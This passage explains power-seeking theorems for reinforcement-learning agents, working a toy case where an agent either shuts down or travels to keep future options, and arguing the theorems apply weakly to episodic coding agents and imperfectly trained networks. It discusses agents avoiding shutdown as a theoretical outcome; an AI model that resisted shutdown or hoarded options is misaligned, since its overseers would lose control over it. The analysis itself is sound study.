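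In a small example, an agent can either shut down now and collect a fixed reward at every step from then on, or travel for ten unrewarded steps and then choose among three end states, each with its own fixed reward per step. If all four rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that travelling is optimal is 0.75 · γ¹⁰, where γ is the discount factor. This chance approaches 75% as γ approaches 1, and is 68% at 0.99, 26% at 0.9 and zero at 0. When γ is below about 0.96, shutting down is optimal for most of these reward functions.

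The theorem for gamma near 1 applies to an agent whose process never ends. The coding agent's episode ends with the test run, so a gamma of 1 in its configuration doesn't put it in the first of these cases. An option that only becomes useful after turn 40 adds nothing to its return. Keeping options open within the 40 turns can still increase the return, for example when the agent saves a backup before a risky edit.

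The theorems also describe optimal policies, and trained networks are rarely optimal, because training starts from a pretrained model, samples a tiny fraction of possible attempts and often penalizes divergence from a reference. The theorems average over reshuffled reward functions, whereas developers choose particular rewards and training produces particular habits. A network can earn high reward without representing reward at all, and then it has no objective for the theorems to apply to. If a network did learn to pursue some goal competently over an open-ended future, the relevant gamma would be the one implicit in that goal, which the training configuration doesn't set.
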